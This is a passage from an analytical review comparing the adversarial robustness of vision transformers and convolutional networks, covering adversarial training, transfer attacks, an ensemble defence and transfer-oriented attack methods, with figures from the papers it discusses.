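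The objection about size is weaker than the one about training. In Shao's main comparison the CNN was the larger network, and among the plain ViTs the small one was more robust than the base-size one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had tested ResNets both smaller and larger than their ViTs. But training did make a difference in Shao's own study, where robustness varied among three differently trained versions of ViT-B/16.

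Bai and colleagues first tested conventionally trained networks by running AutoAttack on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both fell to 0.0%.

The transformer's 4.3-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but it is much smaller than the 17-point gap between Shao's DeiT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, a similar pair tested under the same attack and radius. Bai's DeiT-S was about 8 points less robust than Shao's, and Bai's ResNet was about 5 points more robust than Shao's variant. Bai's group had shortened the usual DeiT training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its regularisation.

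The two networks still differed in training. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and three kinds of strong augmentation, while ResNet-50 used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and none of these augmentations. The remaining 4.3 points could come from self-attention, these training differences, or both. Bai and colleagues did not report the same test for a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT-S's augmentation.

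### What happened after adversarial training

Attacks that change each pixel by up to four grey levels allow a useful comparison only between networks trained to resist them. Bai and colleagues therefore trained both networks on images altered by a single PGD step within that limit. With the transformer's usual training recipe, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD, because strong augmentation and attacks together made the images too hard to learn from. When the researchers introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%.

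DeiT-S then did clearly better than an ordinary ResNet-50. To find out why, the group applied parts of the transformer's training recipe to the ResNet. Training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. The group succeeded when it replaced the ResNet's activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to each number between layers.

ResNets normally use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative:

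ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero, while GELU's changes gradually, from about 0.42 at x = −0.1 to about 0.58 at x = 0.1. Adversarial training relies on gradients to find the altered pictures, and earlier research had found that the jump in ReLU's slope weakens this training.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
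|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU, CNN training recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% | not reported |

Replacing ReLU with GELU in the CNN removed DeiT-S's nine-point lead under AutoAttack. This is the strongest evidence against an inherent advantage for transformers, because the two networks are similar in size and were compared at a radius that matters for security. It shows that a CNN can match a transformer's robustness without self-attention. Testing whether DeiT-S's own robustness depends on GELU would require training a DeiT-S with ReLU. The result also covers only one pair of networks at one radius.

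The abstract describes the finding slightly differently, stating that CNNs can be as robust as transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". In the adversarial-training experiment, the optimiser and augmentation did not help the ResNet. A change to the network itself did help, though any CNN can use the changed part.

A smaller experiment by Shao and colleagues had already suggested the same conclusion. They adapted a pretrained ViT-B/16 to CIFAR-10's 32×32 pictures by shrinking its patches to 4×4 pixels, and called it ViT-B/4. They trained it and two CNNs against attacks of up to eight grey levels. One of their two training methods was TRADES, which penalises a network when its prediction for an attacked picture differs from its prediction for the original.

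| Network trained with TRADES | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.6% | 49.4% | 44.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 81.6% | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/4 | 85.0% | 53.9% | 49.2% |

ViT-B/4 beat the small ResNet but tied with the large CNN. With the other method, ordinary adversarial training using seven PGD steps, WideResNet-34-10 led slightly, 48.4% to 47.6%. The ViT's higher clean accuracy may come from its pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

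Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the ViT had no advantage over the large CNN here. They suggest the ViT might need more data or longer training, since each network had only 20 passes over the training data and other researchers often use hundreds. That is possible, but short training could also have helped the ViT, which started from pretrained weights. Neither adversarial-training study found a transformer more robust than the strongest CNN it tested.

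### Whether one recipe can be fair to both

Shao's group replied to the criticism in the later version of their paper. They wrote that they had deliberately used networks whose developers had tuned them separately, because a single shared training recipe may suit some networks poorly: "one setting could be biased to some models as well".

Bai's results support that general point. When DeiT-S followed the CNN's recipe for adversarial training, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as a ResNet-50 with ReLU. A researcher who used only that recipe would have concluded that the two architectures were equally robust, partly because the recipe suited DeiT-S badly.

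The reply is less convincing as a criticism of Bai and colleagues, who did not use the same settings for every network. In their final comparison, DeiT-S kept AdamW and strong augmentation, and the ResNet kept its own optimiser. Each network had a training recipe that worked for it, which is close to what Shao and colleagues recommend.

Developers tune public models separately, usually for accuracy on unaltered pictures, and that can produce very different levels of robustness, as it did for DeiT-B/16 and ViT-SAM-B/16. A comparison of public models therefore measures the developers' choices as well as the architectures. A fairer test would tune each architecture for robustness and compare the best results. Bai and colleagues came close to this for one pair.

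An experiment with visible patches shows how much the training recipe can matter even without adversarial training. The attacker could cover up to 10% of a picture with four textured patches. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with RandAug, which distorts pictures at random, MixUp, which blends two pictures, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. The gap disappeared when ResNet-50 trained with the same three, reaching 48.6%. With only RandAug and CutMix, it reached 52.4%.

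### Natural shifts are a separate contest

Bai and colleagues found no transformer advantage under attack, but they did find one on unusual pictures when there was no attacker. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A and 4.7 points on pictures with altered textures, and it also did better on corrupted ones. After further tests, the researchers credited this lead mainly to the self-attention architecture rather than the training method.

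In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) questioned whether transformers are more robust to shifts in the data. They compared transformers with newer CNNs, especially ConvNeXt, and found that the CNNs could be as robust, and sometimes more so, with no clear winner. The paper adds little about deliberate attacks, but it does show that the choice of baseline matters there too, since a lead over ResNet-50 may disappear against a more modern CNN.

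### How the claim changed as others cited it

Other researchers dropped some of the early qualifications when they summarised the work. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had written that sufficiently pretrained ViTs were "at least as robust" as ResNets, but Aldahdooh and colleagues reported this as a finding that ViTs were more robust than CNNs of comparable capacity. Benz and colleagues wrote that several studies published at about the same time showed that vision transformers are more robust than CNNs, though they noted that this summary ignored differences of nuance.

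Shao and colleagues argued that ViTs are robust because they learn fewer high-frequency features. Paul and Chen later gave the opposite explanation, attributing the robustness to ViTs' ability to learn those features. Both papers cite Mahmood's paper mainly for its defence that combines several networks, and their summaries of it omit its conclusion that ViTs gave no additional security against a white-box attacker.

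## Attacks transferred between transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood and colleagues found that transfer attacks, which are computed on one network and tried on another, seldom worked between ViTs and CNNs. For this reason they saw a use for transformers, but only against attackers who don't have the weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found very little transfer between the two. Shao and colleagues went further and took the low success rate of attacks transferred from CNNs to ViTs as evidence that ViTs are more robust.

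### How to count a transferred attack

Mahmood and colleagues start with m pictures that both the source network Cᵢ and the target network Cⱼ classify correctly. They alter each picture x, with correct label y, by running an attack Aᵢ on the source. The transfer rate is the share of altered pictures that the target gets wrong:

tᵢⱼ = (1/m) · (number of pictures k with Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ)

Suppose networks P and Q both classify ten pictures correctly. An attacker alters all ten using P's gradients, and Q gets four of them wrong, so the transfer rate from P to Q is 40%. The attacker then alters the ten original pictures using Q's gradients, and P gets two wrong, so the rate from Q to P is 20%. The rates can differ because each direction uses different altered pictures and tests a different network.

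The formula counts the target's errors whether or not the altered picture fooled the source. This matters most for FGSM, which often fails even on the network it was computed for.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead report the drop in the target's accuracy. When accuracy drops from 82.2% to 79.7%, the transfer rate is about 2.5/82.2, or 3%. The conversion is approximate because altering a picture can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one of their pairs, the target's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.0% under attack.

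### Three experiments of very different strength

| | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD with eight steps, and FGSM | FGSM | best of FGSM, PGD and MIM |
| Radius | 1 grey level | up to 0.1, about 25 levels | 0.062, about 16 levels |
| Result | fall in the target's accuracy | the target's error rate | errors on pictures both networks had classified correctly |
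| Pairs within one family | none | yes | yes |

In the main experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which used networks pretrained on JFT-300M, PGD attacks computed on ViTs lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Attacks computed on ResNets lowered the ViTs' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The same attacks did much more damage to the networks they were computed for. ResNet-101x1, for example, had 8.1% accuracy under the attack computed on it and 79.7% under the one computed on ViT-B/16.

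The researchers concluded that changes of one grey level do not transfer between the two architectures. But they did not test transfer between two ResNets or between two ViTs, so their results don't show whether such changes transfer any better within a family. The low transfer rates could be due to the small radius as much as to the difference in architecture.

Mahmood and colleagues allowed changes sixteen times as large and did test pairs within each family. The table shows their transfer rates on ImageNet, with a column for each source network and a row for each target. One sentence in their paper swaps source and target, but their table's caption and the worked examples support this reading.

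| Target ↓ / source → | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R152x4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16, 224 | ViT-L/16, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 89.4% | 24.7% | 15.1% | 44.0% | 43.7% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | – | 18.7% | 12.0% | 40.1% | 40.8% | 23.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 55.3% | 54.1% | – | 28.0% | 40.8% | 40.0% | 34.3% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 24.4% | 26.8% | 24.9% | – | 27.4% | 26.9% | 26.3% |
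| ViT-B/16 | 23.8% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 8.2% | – | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 224×224 | 18.8% | 22.1% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 89.1% | – | 43.4% |
| ViT-L/16, 512×512 | 24.7% | 26.6% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 39.6% | 64.5% | – |

Attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 86.7% of pictures but ViT-B/16 on 23.8%. Attacks computed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of pictures.

Each figure is the highest rate from three attacks, and the rates varied widely by attack. PGD alone transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 on 7.3% of pictures and in the other direction on 21.0%. MIM, which adds momentum to PGD's steps, improved transfer most between models of the same family. It transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 on 86.7% of pictures, compared with 53.3% for FGSM, but from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 on only 23.8%, compared with FGSM's 22.2%.

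PGD often transfers badly because its later steps exploit details of the source network that other networks lack. Researchers call this overfitting, and Mahmood and colleagues limited PGD and MIM to ten steps to reduce it. PGD transferred to a ViT only 7.3% of the time at sixteen levels, so its near-total failure at one level is unsurprising.

### Attacks transfer better from transformers than to them

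Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with FGSM. Error rates were low when attacks computed on CNNs were applied to ViTs, and higher when attacks computed on ViTs were applied to CNNs. At large radii, attacks computed on ViTs sometimes fooled CNNs more often than attacks computed on other CNNs did. Attacks also transferred well among the three plain ViTs and among the CNNs.

They attribute this to the high-frequency patterns they believe CNNs rely on. An attack on a CNN can exploit patterns peculiar to that network, which have little effect on another. A ViT is less sensitive to such patterns, so an attack on it has to change something that other networks also use. This would explain both sides of the asymmetry, but the researchers present it as an assumption and do not test it on the transferred images.

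Their error rate, defined as 100% minus robust accuracy, also includes pictures that the target misclassified before the attack. ViT-S/16 misclassifies 22.4% of unaltered pictures and ShuffleNet 30.6%, so the CNN's error rate starts about eight points higher. Part of the contrast in the grid therefore comes from the difference in clean accuracy.

The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues support the asymmetry itself. They tested four pairs of networks with each of three pretraining datasets, and in all twelve cases PGD attacks computed on the ViT lowered the ResNet's accuracy more than attacks computed on the ResNet lowered the ViT's. Most of the differences were only about a percentage point, but twelve differences in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, even though all the cases share the same 1,000 images.

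However, the asymmetry is not a fixed property of the two architectures, because Mahmood and colleagues found it reversed on CIFAR-100.

| Transfer between | CIFAR-10: ViT to ResNet | CIFAR-10: ResNet to ViT | CIFAR-100: ViT to ResNet | CIFAR-100: ResNet to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-56 | 18.6% | 6.6% | 14.9% | 20.1% |
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-164 | 14.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
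| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-164 | 14.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% |

The same holds for every combination of their three plain ViTs and two ResNets. Attacks transferred better from the ViTs to the ResNets on CIFAR-10, but better from the ResNets to the ViTs on CIFAR-100, even though the architectures and the attack radius were the same. Shao's explanation would have to account for why CNNs exploit peculiar patterns on one dataset of small images but not the other.

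### Low transfer without any transformer

Attacks transfer well between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but they can transfer poorly between other convolutional networks. Attacks computed on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ResNet-50 on only 24.7% of pictures, about the same as the rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. BiT-M-R50x1 and ResNet-50 are both residual convolutional networks with 50 layers, and they differ mainly in pretraining and normalisation. Poor transfer from a convolutional network to a ViT therefore does not by itself show that self-attention makes ViTs resist transferred attacks.

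Attacks crafted against ResNet-50 fooled BiT-M-R50x1 on 55.3% of images, more than twice the rate in the other direction. An asymmetry this large can therefore also arise between two CNNs, neither of which has attention layers.

Transfer was also low within the BiT family, at 24.9% from the smaller network to the larger and 28.0% in the other direction. These two networks share a design and a pretraining dataset but differ greatly in depth and width, so size probably affects transfer as well. On CIFAR-10, where the larger BiT was not as large, the corresponding rates were 51.4% and 75.9%.

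Changing the image size had a similar effect among the transformers. Attacks transferred from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 on 89.1% of pictures when both networks took 224×224 images, but on only 39.6% when ViT-L/16 took 512×512 images. Attacks made on the 512×512 version of ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 about as often (28.0%) as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%). Resizing an altered picture can blur the pattern the attack added, so some of the drop in transfer may be unrelated to how the networks classify.

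The row for BiT-M-R152x4 is the hardest to explain by architecture. Attacks from all six sources, whether ViTs, ResNets or the other BiT, fooled this network on between 24.4% and 27.4% of pictures. With 1,000 pictures per pair, these differences could easily be chance. The network may fail on about a quarter of pictures when any strong pattern of sixteen levels is added to them. A control using random noise of the same size would show how many errors occur without any shared weakness, but the transfer tables don't include one.

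Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a substitute network to imitate the target. The attacker has a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, labels them with the target's predictions, trains the substitute on those labels, and runs MIM on the substitute. The target's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the choice of substitute.

| Target | Substitute | Target's robust accuracy |
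|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | 22.6% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | VGG-16 | 66.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | 79.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | VGG-16 | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT-B/32, not pretrained | 92.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT-B/32, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 53.0% |

When attacks were made with a convolutional substitute, the ViTs were the most robust targets, which fits the idea that their architecture protects them. But attacks made with a transformer substitute that had not been pretrained were even less effective against ViT-L/16. Pretraining that substitute on the dataset used to pretrain ViT-L/16 lowered ViT-L/16's accuracy under attack by almost 40 points. A ViT trained from scratch on so few images is probably a poor classifier and therefore a poor substitute for any model, but matching the architecture was clearly not enough to make an attack transfer.

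These results do not rule out some effect of architecture. Attacks from the two BiTs fooled ViTs less often than ResNets in almost every ImageNet pairing. But differences in pretraining, scale and image size can lower transfer as much as the difference between convolution and attention, and none of the three papers held them fixed while changing the architecture.

### Why low transfer is not robustness

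A white-box attack on network P succeeds if it finds any change to an image, within the attack radius, that fools P. A transfer attack tests whether the same change also fools network Q. A low transfer rate means that changes found for P usually don't fool Q. It doesn't count the many other changes within the radius that may fool Q.

ViT-L/16 with 512×512 images and BiT-M-R152x4 were both vulnerable to adversarial attack, but mostly to different changes. White-box PGD that changed pixel values by up to sixteen levels fooled each network on every test picture. Attacks made on one network fooled the other on only 26.3% of pictures in one direction and 13.5% in the other.

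Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the difference by mapping how networks label one picture as it changes. One axis shows increasing amounts of the change that FGSM would make, and the other shows increasing random noise. The maps for ViTs, BiTs and ResNets look quite different. A self-attention layer can in theory perform a convolution, but the researchers suggest, based on these differences, that trained ViTs may not do this in practice. The maps use only one picture per dataset, so they illustrate the difference more than they test it.

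Vision transformers and convolutional networks misclassify many of the same unaltered photographs, even though they respond to different small changes in an image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the pictures in ImageNet-A, which were selected with the help of a ResNet-50, also fooled ViTs. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 classified 7.0% of them correctly and ResNet-101x1 classified 6.3%.

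### A defence that combines a ViT with a BiT

A defender could still benefit from low transfer by running two networks that fail on different changes to a picture. Mahmood and colleagues tested an ensemble of a ViT-L/16 and a large BiT that returns the answer of one network, chosen at random for each picture. They preferred this to requiring both networks to agree, because that rule also rejects many unaltered pictures.

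A simple calculation makes the ensemble look fairly secure. On ImageNet, an attack computed on the ViT always succeeds against it and transfers to the BiT on 26.3% of images. If the ensemble picks each network half the time, the attack succeeds on (100% + 26.3%)/2, or about 63% of images, leaving a robust accuracy of about 37%.

But this assumes that the attacker uses only one network's gradient. With the weights of both, the attacker can look for changes that fool the two together. The group built such an attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which moves each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of

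G = a · ∇ₓL_BiT + b · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL_ViT

Each gradient points towards higher loss for its network, and the attacker chooses the weights a and b. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The map φ gives more weight to the parts of the picture that the ViT attends to most. The attack computes φ by combining the attention weights from all layers and multiplying the result by the picture.

The balance between a and b matters because the attack uses only the sign of G. If one network's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly every sign, and the other network's gradient has little effect. On ImageNet, equal weights reduced the BiT's accuracy to 0.2% but the ViT's only to 56.7%. With b set to 0.99 and a to 0.01, accuracy was 12.0% for the BiT and 13.3% for the ViT.

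The paper's main text gives SAGA's success rate on the ImageNet ensemble as 91.8%. The two accuracies just quoted come from the supplement and average 12.7%, which implies a success rate of 87.3%. On either figure, the ensemble fails against a white-box attacker. SAGA also succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 84.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

The supplement's figures also show that low transfer rates are a poor measure of shared weaknesses. If the ViT withstood the attack on 13.3% of pictures and the BiT on 12.0%, then at least 74.7% of the altered pictures fooled both networks. Ordinary attacks on one network found changes that fooled both for no more than about a quarter of the pictures.

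The ensemble did much better against attackers who lacked the models' weights. Under RayS, which needs only the predicted labels, it improved robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Against the substitute attack on CIFAR-10, run with all the training data and a pretrained ViT-B/32 as the substitute, the ensemble kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed high, at 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

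The gain under RayS may come as much from the random choice of network as from low transfer. When each query goes to one of two networks at random, the same picture can get different labels on different tries, which misleads a search by trial and error. An attacker who expected this could submit each picture several times and compare the answers. Researchers could separate the two effects by choosing at random between two networks that attacks transfer between easily, such as two ViTs.

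### Attacks designed to transfer

In June 2021, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues asked in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* whether attacks computed on ViTs transferred poorly because of the networks or because of the attack methods. They first ran MIM on DeiTs of different sizes, with pixel changes of up to sixteen levels. The base-size DeiT has about 17 times as many parameters as the tiny one and classifies more accurately, but attacks computed on it transferred less well to ResNet-152 and to a large ViT. Mahmood's ImageNet results show a similar pattern for convolutional networks, with the larger BiT a worse source for attacks on ResNets than the smaller one.

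Naseer and colleagues blamed the poor transfer of attacks from ViTs on the usual attack method, which uses only the class token from the last layer. Each earlier layer also produces a class token, and the network's final classifier can turn any of them into a prediction. A 12-layer ViT thus contains 12 classifiers that share most of their weights. Their method, self-ensemble, raises the loss of all 12 classifiers at once. A change to an image that fools many classifiers is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, so it is more likely to fool another network.

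The early classifiers perform poorly because training adjusts the final classifier only to the last version of the token. In DeiT, the first six layers gave almost no correct answers. The researchers therefore added a small module after each layer and trained it to make that layer's output usable by the final classifier. They call this token refinement. The module also arranges the patch vectors in their original 14×14 grid to recover information about shapes.

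They report that the combined method transferred significantly better to both CNNs and other transformers, and conclude that low transfer was "only due to" poor attacks. The improvement shows that the attack was part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out that the networks also contributed. To justify "only", a better attack would have to make transfer between families nearly as high as transfer within a family.

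In September 2021, Wei, Chen and colleagues introduced the Pay No Attention attack in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. The attack treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so it follows only the gradient through the values. They reasoned that the gradient through the weights is too specific to the source network.

In a demonstration with ViT-B/16 as the source and a radius of sixteen levels, dropping the attention gradients raised the attack's success rate on other networks from 29.9% to 42.5%. Jain and Dutta later strengthened white-box attacks on ViTs by restoring the gradient through the attention weights. The two findings are compatible because details of the source's attention help an attack on the source itself but can weaken an attack on another network.

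Wei and colleagues combined this with PatchOut, which alters only a random selection of patches at each step so that the attack doesn't depend on one particular combination. They also added a term that favours larger overall changes within the radius. The table shows results averaged over their eight transformer targets, and all the sources were also transformers. BIM is a multi-step attack almost identical to PGD. The skip gradient method (SGM) reduces the part of the gradient that passes through each block's layers, so that a larger share comes through the connections that bypass them.

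| Attack | Average success on eight transformers |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.6% |
| BIM | 26.2% |
| MIM | 49.1% |
| SGM | 52.3% |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 58.7% |

The best method succeeded almost three times as often as FGSM, the attack Shao's group had used, and more than twice as often as BIM. A low transfer rate measured with either of those attacks is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do. Most of the gain came from momentum, which was already part of MIM, the 2018 attack that Mahmood's group used. In the same test, self-ensemble without token refinement did worse than MIM on all eight targets, although its averages may cover fewer source models because the method does not suit every transformer.

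For transfer across families, Wei and colleagues report an average improvement over MIM and SGM of 27.68% on ordinary CNNs and 23.52% on CNNs trained to resist attacks. The improvement on transformer targets is smaller, at 15.86%, and the averages in the table show that this is a relative increase, equal to 6 to 10 percentage points. If the researchers calculated the CNN figures in the same way, a 40% transfer rate to ordinary CNNs would rise to about 51%. That gain is substantial, but the attack would still fail on about half the images.

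Both new methods need a transformer as the source, so they improve attacks from ViTs on CNNs but cannot be used to retest the low transfer from CNNs to ViTs that had made transformers look robust. However, an attacker targeting a ViT has little reason to start from a CNN, because public ViT weights are easy to obtain and, with ordinary MIM, attacks computed on ViT-L/16 already fooled ViT-B/16 on 90.9% of images.
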